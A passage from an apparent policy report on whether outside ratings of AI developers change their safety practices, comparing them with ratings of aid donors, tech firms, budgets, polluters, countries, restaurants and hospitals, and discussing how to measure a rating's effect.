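xAI also failed to answer the Institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, which cost it some credit. But the panel's main criticisms were that xAI had not tested whether its models could automate AI research and that nobody had clear authority to act when a model crossed a danger threshold. A completed survey would have helped only if xAI had unpublished answers to those criticisms.

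Mistral did not answer either. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times", according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story carried by NDTV. After finishing last, Mistral disputed the Institute's method, which a developer can do with almost no effort and without committing to any change in practice.

Meta was the only company whose letter grade rose in summer 2026. It had published a more detailed safety framework, run more tests and extended its vulnerability-reporting rewards to cover catastrophic risks. Its score rose only slightly, by between 0.02 and 0.32 points judging by the grade boundaries. It climbed from sixth place to fourth in large part because every other company that had held a D did worse.

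At the start of December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's website still listed the summer edition as its most recent index.

SaferAI has also published several rounds of scores, most recently in July 2026, but its first rounds can't be used to track companies over time. It changed what it scored between 2024 and 2025, so a company's score could have changed even if the company had not.

### Weaker pledges to pause

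Developers did not improve in every area that raters tracked. Several had promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it became dangerous before they had adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported that by summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these pledges.

Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less cautiously. The panel found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked. One panellist thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

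A conditional pledge is much weaker than it looks. When two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their promise, even if both have crossed their own danger thresholds. The companies can fairly reply that if only the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones may take the lead. But that implies their original pledges, for which they had been getting credit, were unrealistic.

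The same four companies still had the four best grades for safety frameworks, from Anthropic's B- to Meta's C-. This ranking is reasonable, since Anthropic's new framework also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and several of the other companies had no framework. But weakening a pledge can lower a company's overall score only slightly, because safety frameworks are one of six equally weighted domains. A drop of a full letter grade in that domain would reduce the overall score by 0.17 points.

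Four developers under repeated public scrutiny weakened one of their most important safety commitments, and Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same. It is impossible to tell from the grades whether the developers would have weakened their pledges sooner or further without the ratings.

The Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other leading developers stopping too, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

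### Which changes the ratings caused

A few changes can be traced to a rating quite confidently, because the rater made a request and the developer gave a specific answer. In 2024 developers included previously unpublished facts in reports that the Transparency Index team had requested, and some set up internal procedures for preparing them. In 2025 the team's questions led some companies to disclose how they protect model weights.

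These answers concern disclosure, however. There is much less evidence that ratings have led developers to adopt new safeguards, run additional tests or delay releases.

The effect on disclosure was also uneven. After the second edition, Bommasani and colleagues reported very little progress on some indicators, including outside access to training data and evaluations of whether safeguards work, and recommended that policymakers consider intervening in those areas. Training data was still one of the most opaque subjects in 2025, despite three rounds of scoring.

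Meta introduced a new safety framework after the Future of Life Institute criticised the company in earlier editions of its index, but it is unclear whether the criticism prompted the change. The Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States. A company preparing for those deadlines would have had to do much of this work even if nobody had graded it.

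Companies rarely explain why they change their disclosures, and they often have several reasons at once. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call attribution notoriously difficult, but they conclude that the index likely contributed to the improvement in 2024, alongside other pressures.

### The "Gender Shades" audits

The best-controlled evidence that publicly naming AI companies changes their products comes from an earlier technology, software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They assembled 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin tone. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but a far higher share of darker-skinned women.

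Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They tested the three companies named in the first study, plus Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows.

| Company | Named in the first study | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
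| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a lot, while the unnamed companies had error rates similar to those of the named companies in the first test. This suggests that the improvement was not industry-wide. There is also direct evidence of the study's influence, since IBM responded to it publicly in February 2018 and announced a more accurate version of its system.

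The comparison has an important gap because nobody had run the first test on Amazon's and Kairos's products. Their error rates may have been even higher in 2017 and fallen since. With only five companies, differences in size or engineering skill could also have affected the results. Even so, the evidence is stronger than any available for today's ratings, because the researchers compared publicly criticized companies with others that were not.

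The audits were also easier to act on than most of today's ratings because they tested products instead of documents, as the Frontier Hazard Tracker does, and identified specific failures. An engineer at Microsoft could reproduce the failure, retrain the system and check whether it had worked. A D for governance doesn't give a company's engineers a specific failure to fix in this way.

In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Within days Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. The audits, which people sometimes credit with these decisions, had helped make bias in facial analysis a public issue, but the companies acted more than two years after the first audit, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon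 had publicly disputed the second audit's methods in 2019, so it is especially unlikely to have acted on that audit alone.

### How to measure the effect of a rating

Bommasani and colleagues applied this design to the 2024 Transparency Index, comparing the eight developers that already had a score with the six that did not. The two groups' average scores were within a point of each other, so having been publicly scored the year before seems to have made little difference.

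The index may still have had an effect. All 14 developers could read the indicators and wrote reports, so both groups were exposed to it in 2024. The result suggests that being asked for information mattered more than having been publicly ranked. Alternatively, the six newcomers may have been unusually open companies, since they had volunteered and several others had refused.

A better study would compare practices instead of companies. Raters could list, say, 80 disclosures, pair them by similar burden and importance, and randomly choose one from each pair for the public index. They would check which of the 80 each developer made before announcing the index and again a year later, but tell developers about only the 40 being scored. If disclosure rose by 15 percentage points for the scored items and 10 for the unscored ones, the estimated effect of the index would be 5 points. The other 10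 would reflect pressures that affected both groups, such as new laws.

This design could misestimate the index's effect. A developer that sets up a team to answer the index may become more open about unscored items too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. It may also move effort away from unscored items, which would make the effect look larger. With only a dozen or so companies, a policy change at one of them could also shift the result noticeably.

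Researchers could use existing data to test whether scoring increases disclosure, which would cost less than a randomized study. Wan and colleagues added 55 indicators to the index in 2025, and archived websites and model cards could show how often developers had disclosed those facts in 2023 and 2024. If disclosure rose faster on the indicators already in the index than on the ones added later, that would be some evidence that scoring works. It would be weaker evidence than a randomized study would provide, because the team chose the new indicators deliberately, partly to cover subjects that had recently become more important.

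Neither study would show whether developers had become safer unless it also measured their conduct. The researchers could apply the same approach to tests that outsiders can run, publishing the results of some and keeping others private. If a model improved only on the published tests, its developer probably trained it for those tests. If it improved on both kinds more than models from developers with unpublished results, that would be much better evidence that a rating had changed the product.

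## What indices run by outside groups achieved in other fields

Non-profits, research firms and international bodies scored governments and companies long before anyone scored AI developers. Few of these raters had legal power over those they rated, and several of their indices ran long enough for researchers to compare how the governments and companies behaved before and after scoring began.

### Aid donors

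The Aid Transparency Index, like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores only disclosure. Publish What You Fund, a small British non-profit, checks what foreign-aid donors publish about their projects and budgets and ranks the donors. In 2020 the index covered 47 donors and used 35 indicators. *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index* (Weaver, 2020) describes hundreds of hours spent each year gathering and validating data, with "a heavy dose of donor cat herding".

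*A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) examines whether the Aid Transparency Index changed what donors did. The index's scores were not enough to answer this, because a donor has no score until it enters the index. Honig and Weaver therefore built a separate dataset of donor transparency from 2006 to 2013, which let them compare donors before and after inclusion. They also conducted interviews, and *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, a summary Weaver wrote for the website of the index's rater, Publish What You Fund, gives the total as 465 people in seven countries.

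Honig and Weaver conclude that the Aid Transparency Index influenced powerful donors, but they also stress that donors responded very differently. Results varied even among US government agencies. In 2013 the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a small agency whose only job is giving aid, ranked first and China's commerce ministry ranked last. The State and Defense departments scored far lower than the Millennium Challenge Corporation, although they answered to the same president and Congress.

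Honig and Weaver found that the index worked mainly by influencing officials inside the donor agencies, through professional norms, learning and peer pressure, and that voters and aid recipients had little to do with it. Officials who handle aid data at one agency know their counterparts at others, and a low rank is embarrassing among colleagues even if no newspaper reports it. The indicators also gave these officials a specific list of what to publish. This explanation fits the American pattern fairly well, because aid is a secondary task for a defence department and few people there build a career on doing it transparently.

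Publish What You Fund also attributes the index's authority partly to its independence as the rater and partly to its work with donors and outside reviewers to check each rating. This explanation warrants some caution because it appears on the website of the organisation it praises, although the underlying study went through academic peer review.

There is much less evidence that people in recipient countries used the data. For *Avoiding Data Graveyards* (2017), AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, interviewed officials, donors and civil society groups in Honduras, Senegal and Timor-Leste. It found many obstacles to using published data, including that people did not know the data existed or did not trust it. In 2020, after a decade of work on the subject, Weaver was still calling for support to help the index deliver "better, more accountable" aid. In the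 first stage of Fung, Graham and Weil's action cycle, organisations disclose information, and in the later stages users respond to it. The index seems to have achieved the first stage without much response from users.

An index can probably influence AI developers through their staff, as it did with aid donors. Several developers set up internal procedures to answer the Transparency Index team, which fits Honig and Weaver's account. But aid donors had already agreed that they should publish their data. At a 2011 summit in Busan, South Korea, they promised to do so in a common format by the end of 2015, and the aid index measured their progress. AI developers have made no such general promise. Of the eight White House commitments, according to Wang and colleagues, only the one on public reporting required companies to make information public. An employee of an AI developer who wants it to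 publish more therefore has to argue for the principle of publishing as well as for the time to do the work.

### Digital rights

Ranking Digital Rights is the closest precedent because it rates technology companies, and several of them, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba, now build large AI models. Rebecca MacKinnon founded it at the think tank New America. Its first index, in 2015, scored 16 internet and telecommunications companies on their published policies about privacy and freedom of expression. Like the Stanford-led team, its researchers send companies their preliminary results and invite corrections.

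The organisation documents many policy changes by the companies it rates. Apple gained the most in the 2018 edition, eight percentage points, and much of that came from better reports on government demands for user data. Apple also put information on its website that specialists already knew but that the company had never officially published. Similarly, some of the points AI developers gained in 2024 came from facts that had been easy to disclose all along.

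Apple made a more consequential change in 2020, when it published a human rights policy after pressure from campaigners and investors. Ranking Digital Rights had marked the company down for making no public commitment to freedom of expression. The campaign group SumOfUs then put forward a shareholder proposal on the subject, prompted largely by Apple's removal of apps in China. In February 2020, the proposal won about 40% of the votes, a very high share for one that management opposes.

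The index may have helped by documenting the gap, but campaigners had much other evidence about Apple in China, and the vote probably mattered more than the score. The new policy also did little to resolve the original complaint. It committed Apple to following local law, and in April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. A rater that scores policies could still give points for a commitment that any government order can override.

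The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network of institutional shareholders, has also drawn on the index's findings when writing to companies. The effect of such letters depends on shareholders having some power over the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so a proposal he opposes would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

An index's influence can disappear quickly, as it did at Twitter. The company ranked first among the large platforms in the 2022 edition, published that April. Elon Musk bought it in October and, despite its high rank, dismissed its entire human rights team within about a week. If ratings work mainly by helping sympathetic employees win arguments, as they seem to have done with aid donors, a new owner can undo years of progress by dismissing those employees.

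Ranking Digital Rights has moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social and environmental goals, and published a new edition on the biggest platforms in 2025. Its evidence of influence consists mostly of changes that followed a low score, without a comparison to similar companies it did not rate. Over the same years, the European Union introduced strict privacy rules and the Cambridge Analytica scandal damaged Facebook, so technology companies had strong reasons to revise their privacy policies anyway. The record makes it plausible that a persistent rater can get technology companies to publish better policies, but gives much less reason to expect changes in their most profitable or politically sensitive practices.

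### Published budgets

The Open Budget Survey is useful because it measures transparency and oversight separately. The International Budget Partnership, a non-profit based in Washington, has run it since 2006. Independent researchers in each country answer a questionnaire, an anonymous expert reviews their answers, and the government can comment on them. Some questions cover whether the government publishes eight budget documents and what they contain. Others cover what the legislature and the national auditor do, such as whether a committee examines the budget before it is approved.

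Governments still publish too little by the survey's standard. In 2023 the average transparency score across 125 countries was 45 out of 100, below the 61 that the Partnership considers enough for an informed public debate.

Countries with open budgets tend to have stronger legislatures and auditors, but this correlation is weak evidence that publication causes scrutiny. Wealthy democracies are likely to have both, and a strong legislature may be the reason a government publishes its budget.

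South Africa is a good test because it had both excellent transparency and a serious failure of oversight. It came first in the survey in 2010 and tied for first with New Zealand in 2017. For most of the years between, businesspeople close to President Jacob Zuma were diverting money from state-owned companies. The judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo later concluded that parliament had largely failed to hold the executive to account. Members of the governing party had the documents and the legal authority to ask questions, but many lacked the will to use them. The Public Protector, an official ombudsman with investigative powers, and journalists with leaked emails did much more than parliament to expose the scheme.

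The high score was not exactly wrong, because the survey concentrates on the central government's budget and much of the looting took place in companies such as Eskom, the electricity utility, and Transnet, which runs freight rail and ports. Ratings of AI developers could have the same gap. Their indicators could cover a company's published model cards thoroughly but miss the most dangerous use of a model if it takes place inside the company, before release.

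South Africa's Auditor-General had been reporting irregular spending for years, but departments often ignored the findings. Parliament responded by changing the law. Since April 2019 the Auditor-General has been able to refer suspected irregularities for investigation and, if officials fail to act, ultimately make the responsible official repay the loss. Publishing the findings had identified the problem, but departments had little reason to respond until auditors had a sanction.

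Better-controlled research suggests that publishing information can have consequences when it is specific and reaches people who already have the power to punish. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they had spent federal money and released the findings. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities audited before the 2004 elections with those audited afterwards. Voters were less likely to re-elect mayors whose audits revealed corruption, and the effect was larger where a local radio station could broadcast the results.

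This evidence supports publishing specific findings about AI developers but gives little reason to expect much from general scores. The Brazilian auditors could inspect the accounts, a named mayor was responsible for what they found, and voters were due to decide within months whether to keep that mayor. A person who reads that a developer scored 35 out of 100 has no comparable decision to make. Legislatures are also in a weaker position with AI than with budgets, because a government normally needs their approval to spend money, while a developer generally doesn't need it to release a model.

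### Polluting companies

Studies of environmental ratings come closest to showing that a private rating changed companies' conduct as well as their documents. KLD Research and Analytics was an American firm that rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid socially irresponsible ones. In 2001 it expanded its coverage to roughly the 1,000 largest listed American companies, and in 2003 it added about 2,000 smaller ones. This helped researchers because companies were rated because of their size and did not choose to take part.

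Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used the expansion to study several hundred firms. They expected a poor rating to have the most effect where improvement was cheap or the firm had more to gain from it. Firms that received a poor rating later reduced their toxic emissions more than unrated firms and firms with better ratings. The difference came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply.

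Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, then asked whether ratings also affect firms through their competitors. They followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. They identified each firm's product-market peers by comparing the wording of the business descriptions in companies' annual filings, and calculated the share of those peers that KLD had rated in the previous year. They tested whether a firm's emissions fell as that share rose, controlling for its size, its number of facilities and the general downward trend in emissions.

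On average, rated firms cut emissions more when KLD had rated more of their peers, but unrated firms showed no clear response. The results changed when Sharkey and Bromley separated industries by how heavily the government regulated them. The table gives the change in emissions associated with each additional percentage point of rated peers, calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Firm's own rating | Less regulated industries | More regulated industries |
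|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | 26% lower |
| Good, mixed or neutral | 9% lower | 11% lower |
| Unrated | No clear change | 7% lower |

The direction of the results deserves more weight than their size, which is not believable if taken literally. The estimates imply that a poorly rated firm in a regulated industry would cut its emissions by 95% if the share of rated peers rose by ten percentage points. One likely reason is that the model uses the logarithm of emissions plus one pound, so a small polluter that goes from 1,000 pounds to zero counts as much as a large one that cuts its emissions a thousandfold. Poor ratings were also rare, at about 8% of observations.

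Sharkey and Bromley found that firms with acceptable ratings reduced their emissions about as much as firms with poor ones, and that both groups did better than unrated firms. This only partly agrees with the earlier study, and suggests that scrutiny may affect firms as much as a poor rating does. The 2024 Transparency Index had a somewhat similar result. Developers that already had a public score did no better than newcomers that had answered the same questions.

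Among poorly rated firms, only those in more competitive industries cut emissions as KLD rated more of their peers. Regulation made a similar difference. Sharkey and Bromley advise policymakers to treat ratings as a complement to regulation and competition, not as a reliable substitute. They think ratings influence firms because customers, competitors or regulators might react to them.

These studies could measure firms' conduct using data that the rater had not produced, a great advantage over anything available for AI. American law requires factories in certain industries to report their toxic emissions, and the government inspects sites and fines firms that misreport. Sharkey and Bromley also checked whether firms were simply reporting false figures. If they were, the reductions should have been smaller for firms based in states with frequent inspections, where lying was riskier, but they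 were not. This is decent evidence that the reductions were real, although a firm's factories may be in a different state from its headquarters.

Raters of AI developers have no record comparable to emissions data. The closest equivalent would be a compulsory register of safety incidents, with penalties for omissions. Without one, researchers who tried to repeat the pollution studies on AI developers would struggle to distinguish a safer developer from one that writes better reports.

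The results on unrated firms also matter for AI, because several large companies have no score in the latest Transparency Index. If AI developers behave like the firms in this study, scoring their competitors would put little pressure on these companies unless regulators were also watching the industry. Sharkey and Bromley add that unrated firms might take longer to respond than the four years they studied.

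More recent research is less encouraging about ratings aimed at investors. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2022), by Florian Berg, Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel, examined what happened when MSCI, a large rating firm, raised or lowered a company's environmental, social and governance rating. Many ratings fail because investors do not react, but in this case funds that specialise in responsible investment sold shares in downgraded companies, and the share prices suffered in the long run. The companies still changed only some of their governance practices, not their environmental or social ones, and their capital spending did not change noticeably.

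A good rating can lead companies to do less of what earned it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study in which companies gave less to charity after a rater recognized them as generous donors. The researchers think managers feared attention from shareholders who saw donations as a waste of money, and analysts and institutional investors did eventually penalize highly rated companies. The generous companies had given more than others for many years before the rating, so the fall was not just a return to normal after one unusually generous year.

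Safety work at an AI developer differs from charity because it can prevent lawsuits and help win cautious customers. But some of it, such as delaying a release for more tests, has an obvious drawback. A developer whose investors care most about speed might prefer a middling safety grade to a conspicuously good one. This might also explain why large developers cluster in the middle of the Transparency Index, though nobody has tested it.

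### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking had more influence than any other index here, and it ended in scandal. From 2003 to 2019 the Bank published annual reports on business regulation, measuring, for example, how long it took to register a company or get a construction permit. Starting with the 2006 edition, it combined these measures into a single ranking of countries, which eventually covered 190.

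In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined the effects of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. They found that governments changed their rules in response to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so, even though the Bank had no mandate over countries' business regulations. They combined statistics on reforms with an analysis of media coverage, an experiment on American portfolio managers and a detailed study of India.

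India's government aimed to enter the top 50 of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. It assigned parts of the ranking to different ministries and started ranking its own states in the same way. Between the editions published in 2014 and 2019, India climbed from 142nd to 63rd. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that Indian politicians expected a better rank to help them with voters and foreign investors, and that officials cared about their reputations.

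Politicians' expectations may have mattered more than what investors did. In a 2011 paper for the World Bank, Dinuk Jayasuriya found that countries with better rankings attracted more foreign investment on average, but that the relationship was not statistically significant among developing countries alone. A ranking can evidently change behaviour for years because politicians believe investors are reading it. This gives raters of AI developers some hope, since they would only need to convince companies that customers or regulators might act. But companies may stop believing this if a developer gets an F and loses no business.

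The Bank also had financial leverage that most raters lack. It lends to many of the countries it ranked, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation used one of the Doing Business measures when choosing which countries could receive its aid. A government could therefore gain money fairly directly from a better score. No rater of AI developers lends to them or has a partner that distributes billions of dollars partly on the basis of its scores.

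Many of the reforms improved a country's ranking more than they improved conditions for firms. For India, the Bank collected data only on Mumbai and Delhi, so a reform in those two cities counted in full even if nothing changed elsewhere. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, 2015) compared the official times in Doing Business with the times firms reported in separate surveys. The official time to get a permit was a poor guide to how long firms waited, because well-connected firms got their permits faster than others. An AI developer's safety framework could be an equally poor guide to what the developer does when a launch is due.

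The ranking's success also gave countries a reason to influence it. In 2020, World Bank staff reported data irregularities internally, and the Bank suspended publication. Its review found improper changes to the data for four countries. China should have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th, while the corrections did not change the United Arab Emirates' rank.

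The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff over China's position while the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. It named Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive at the time and had become head of the International Monetary Fund by 2021. She rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in her post. The Bank discontinued Doing Business the day it released the report.

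Most of the corrections were small, but readers had trusted the ranking because they thought the Bank was neutral, and they had no way to detect the altered data. The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, began in 2024 with 50 economies. It publishes more of its underlying data, asks firms about their experience as well as experts about the law, and gives no single overall ranking. This makes it more trustworthy, but it may well have less influence because politicians have no single rank to boast about.

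Raters of AI developers are much smaller than the World Bank and have had less reason to skew their results. That could change if their grades start to affect contracts or legislation. Arrangements such as SaferAI's work on G42's framework would then raise the same suspicion that the Bank's appeal for capital did, and raters that publish their evidence would be better able to answer it.

### When indices without legal power worked

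Organisations improved most readily when someone inside them wanted the change and could make it with little expense or effort. An aid agency could publish a spreadsheet it already had, and a factory could fix leaking pipes. Large AI developers have employees who would like to disclose more, so ratings will probably keep leading to better model cards and clearer policies. A rating alone seems much less likely to lead a developer to postpone an important release. Apple, which improved its policies while continuing to remove apps in China, is a closer parallel to that decision than an aid agency publishing its data.

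Indices also worked better when the organisations they rated had a recognised peer group. Donors compared themselves with other donors, and polluters responded more when KLD rated their direct competitors. The Frontier Model Forum is the beginning of such a group for AI developers. Wang and colleagues found that its six members had the six highest scores on the White House commitments. Membership may encourage good practice, but the members are also some of the largest and best-staffed companies in the study, so they might have scored well without it. Developers outside the group, such as DeepSeek and xAI, have less reason to care what its members think.

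Rated organisations also needed to believe that somebody powerful was paying attention. For polluters this was most plausibly the regulator, and for governments in the Doing Business ranking it was foreign investors and donors. Where that audience ignored the information, as South Africa's parliament did, oversight was very poor despite good transparency scores. An AI rater could therefore achieve more by persuading one large government buyer to ask about a specific indicator than by adding another 50 indicators.

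Doing Business benefited from having few serious rivals, so a government could not easily cite a more favorable ranking. AI developers' scores vary so much between raters that a developer can easily cite a favorable one. If the raters agreed on a small set of common indicators and kept them unchanged for several years, developers would find it harder to choose a flattering score, and researchers could compare one year with the next. The raters would still need to protect those indicators from manipulation by the companies they rate, because companies gain the most from manipulating a dominant index.

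## What grades and disclosures required by law achieved in other fields

Raters of AI developers mostly rely on what companies choose to publish, but a public authority can compel companies to disclose information or send inspectors to collect it. Economists have studied the effects of such measures on restaurants, hospitals, workplaces, mines and water suppliers. Their findings are mostly encouraging, but a famous one about restaurants has held up poorly, and publishing hospitals' results seems to have harmed some patients.

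### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county, whose inspectors had been scoring restaurants' hygiene for years, voted to make restaurants display the results in their windows as letter grades. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a grade card after every inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

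*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results and confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90, but about ten of those 15 points came from two changes to the county's scoring rules. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. This estimate relies mainly on comparing scores before and after the cards were introduced, because every restaurant inspected afterward got one.

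The evidence on customers is stronger because restaurants awaiting their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and reduced it by about 1% at those with a C.

Higher scores did not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the grade cards were introduced, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking small violations to avoid giving restaurants a B. Raters of AI developers could face a similar temptation if a contract depended on a grade, because some developers are within a few hundredths of a point of the next grade.

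Jin and Leslie therefore looked for an effect on health. They compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders. In 1998 food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Using a statistical model, they attributed a 20% reduction to the compulsory cards.

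This result became influential. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of successful disclosure in *Full Disclosure*, the book that introduced the action cycle. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the health result in 61% of the debates it identified over whether to adopt grading.

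Ho and colleagues had believed the result too. They were designing a randomized trial of grading in Seattle when they realized that hospital admissions for food-related illness were too rare and erratic for a trial to reliably detect even a 20% effect. To find out how the Los Angeles study had detected one, they extended its five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected the illness reports that California requires doctors and laboratories to file.

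The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which investigators had traced mainly to a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and were falling well before restaurant grading began. They also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
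|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the model still estimated a 24% fall in food-related admissions, close to the 27% it estimated for Los Angeles with the researchers' own data.

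The model also wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this mistake reduces the estimated effect from 27% to 18%. Also limiting the comparison group to the rest of Southern California, which had the same outbreak, reduces the effect to zero. Changing the comparison group without correcting the mistake leaves the estimate at 27%.

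The grades may have affected health even though the estimated effect was zero. The margin of error runs from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier abstract that the improved methods could miss a substantial effect.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but said it remained pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. Salmonella cases also fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998, twice as fast as in Los Angeles, and a policy is unlikely to have a larger effect in a neighboring county than in the county that adopted it.

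The evidence that restaurant grades prevented illness is weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which are still decent evidence that grades changed how restaurants scored and where people ate. Nobody rechecked the health result for about 15 years, even though it was shaping policy in many cities. Claims that ratings have made AI developers safer deserve at least as much caution, because they rest on much less data.

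Grading has also worked unevenly elsewhere. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. It found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors' scores in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

### Hospital report cards

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, and both states also published results for individual surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because hospitals that took the hardest cases would otherwise have looked the worst. But surgeons can see signs of frailty that are missing from the states' data, so they can improve their published results by turning frail patients away.

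Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 2% risk of death and 20 frail ones who each have a 15% risk. The expected death rate is 4.6%. If the surgeon refuses ten of the frail patients, the expected rate falls to 3.4%, and those ten go without an operation they may have needed. If the state's data don't capture frailty, the surgeon will seem to have improved by a quarter without becoming more skilful.

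Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They followed all elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, about 1.77 million people, rather than only those who had surgery. A heart attack usually sends people to hospital whether or not the state publishes report cards, so surgeons could not choose who belonged to this group.

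The surgeons seemed to become more selective about patients. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, with 4% to 5% lower hospital spending in the year before their operation, while heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients.

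Outcomes worsened for sicker patients, whom Dranove and colleagues defined as those who had already been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. These patients became less likely to have angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by roughly half a point, from 5.5%. Deaths among them rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending per patient rose by 3% to 4%.

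One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good.

Meanwhile, the published results improved. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier researchers had studied only these patients and concluded that the report cards dramatically improved care. But Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

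The study covers at most the first four years of report cards, and hospitals may have improved later as they learned from their results or as weak surgeons left. Only two states published report cards, so another change in one of them could also have affected the outcome. But sicker patients still did worse when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, so regional trends are unlikely to explain the harm.

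A rating of AI developers could backfire in a similar way if it counted the dangerous behaviours or incidents each developer reported. The developer that searched hardest would report the most, and a careless one could score well by barely looking. Current ratings mostly avoid this by giving credit for running and disclosing tests rather than for clean results. A rater that wanted to score results would need something like the heart attack group, such as the same tests for every model a developer uses, including those it hasn't released.

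### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

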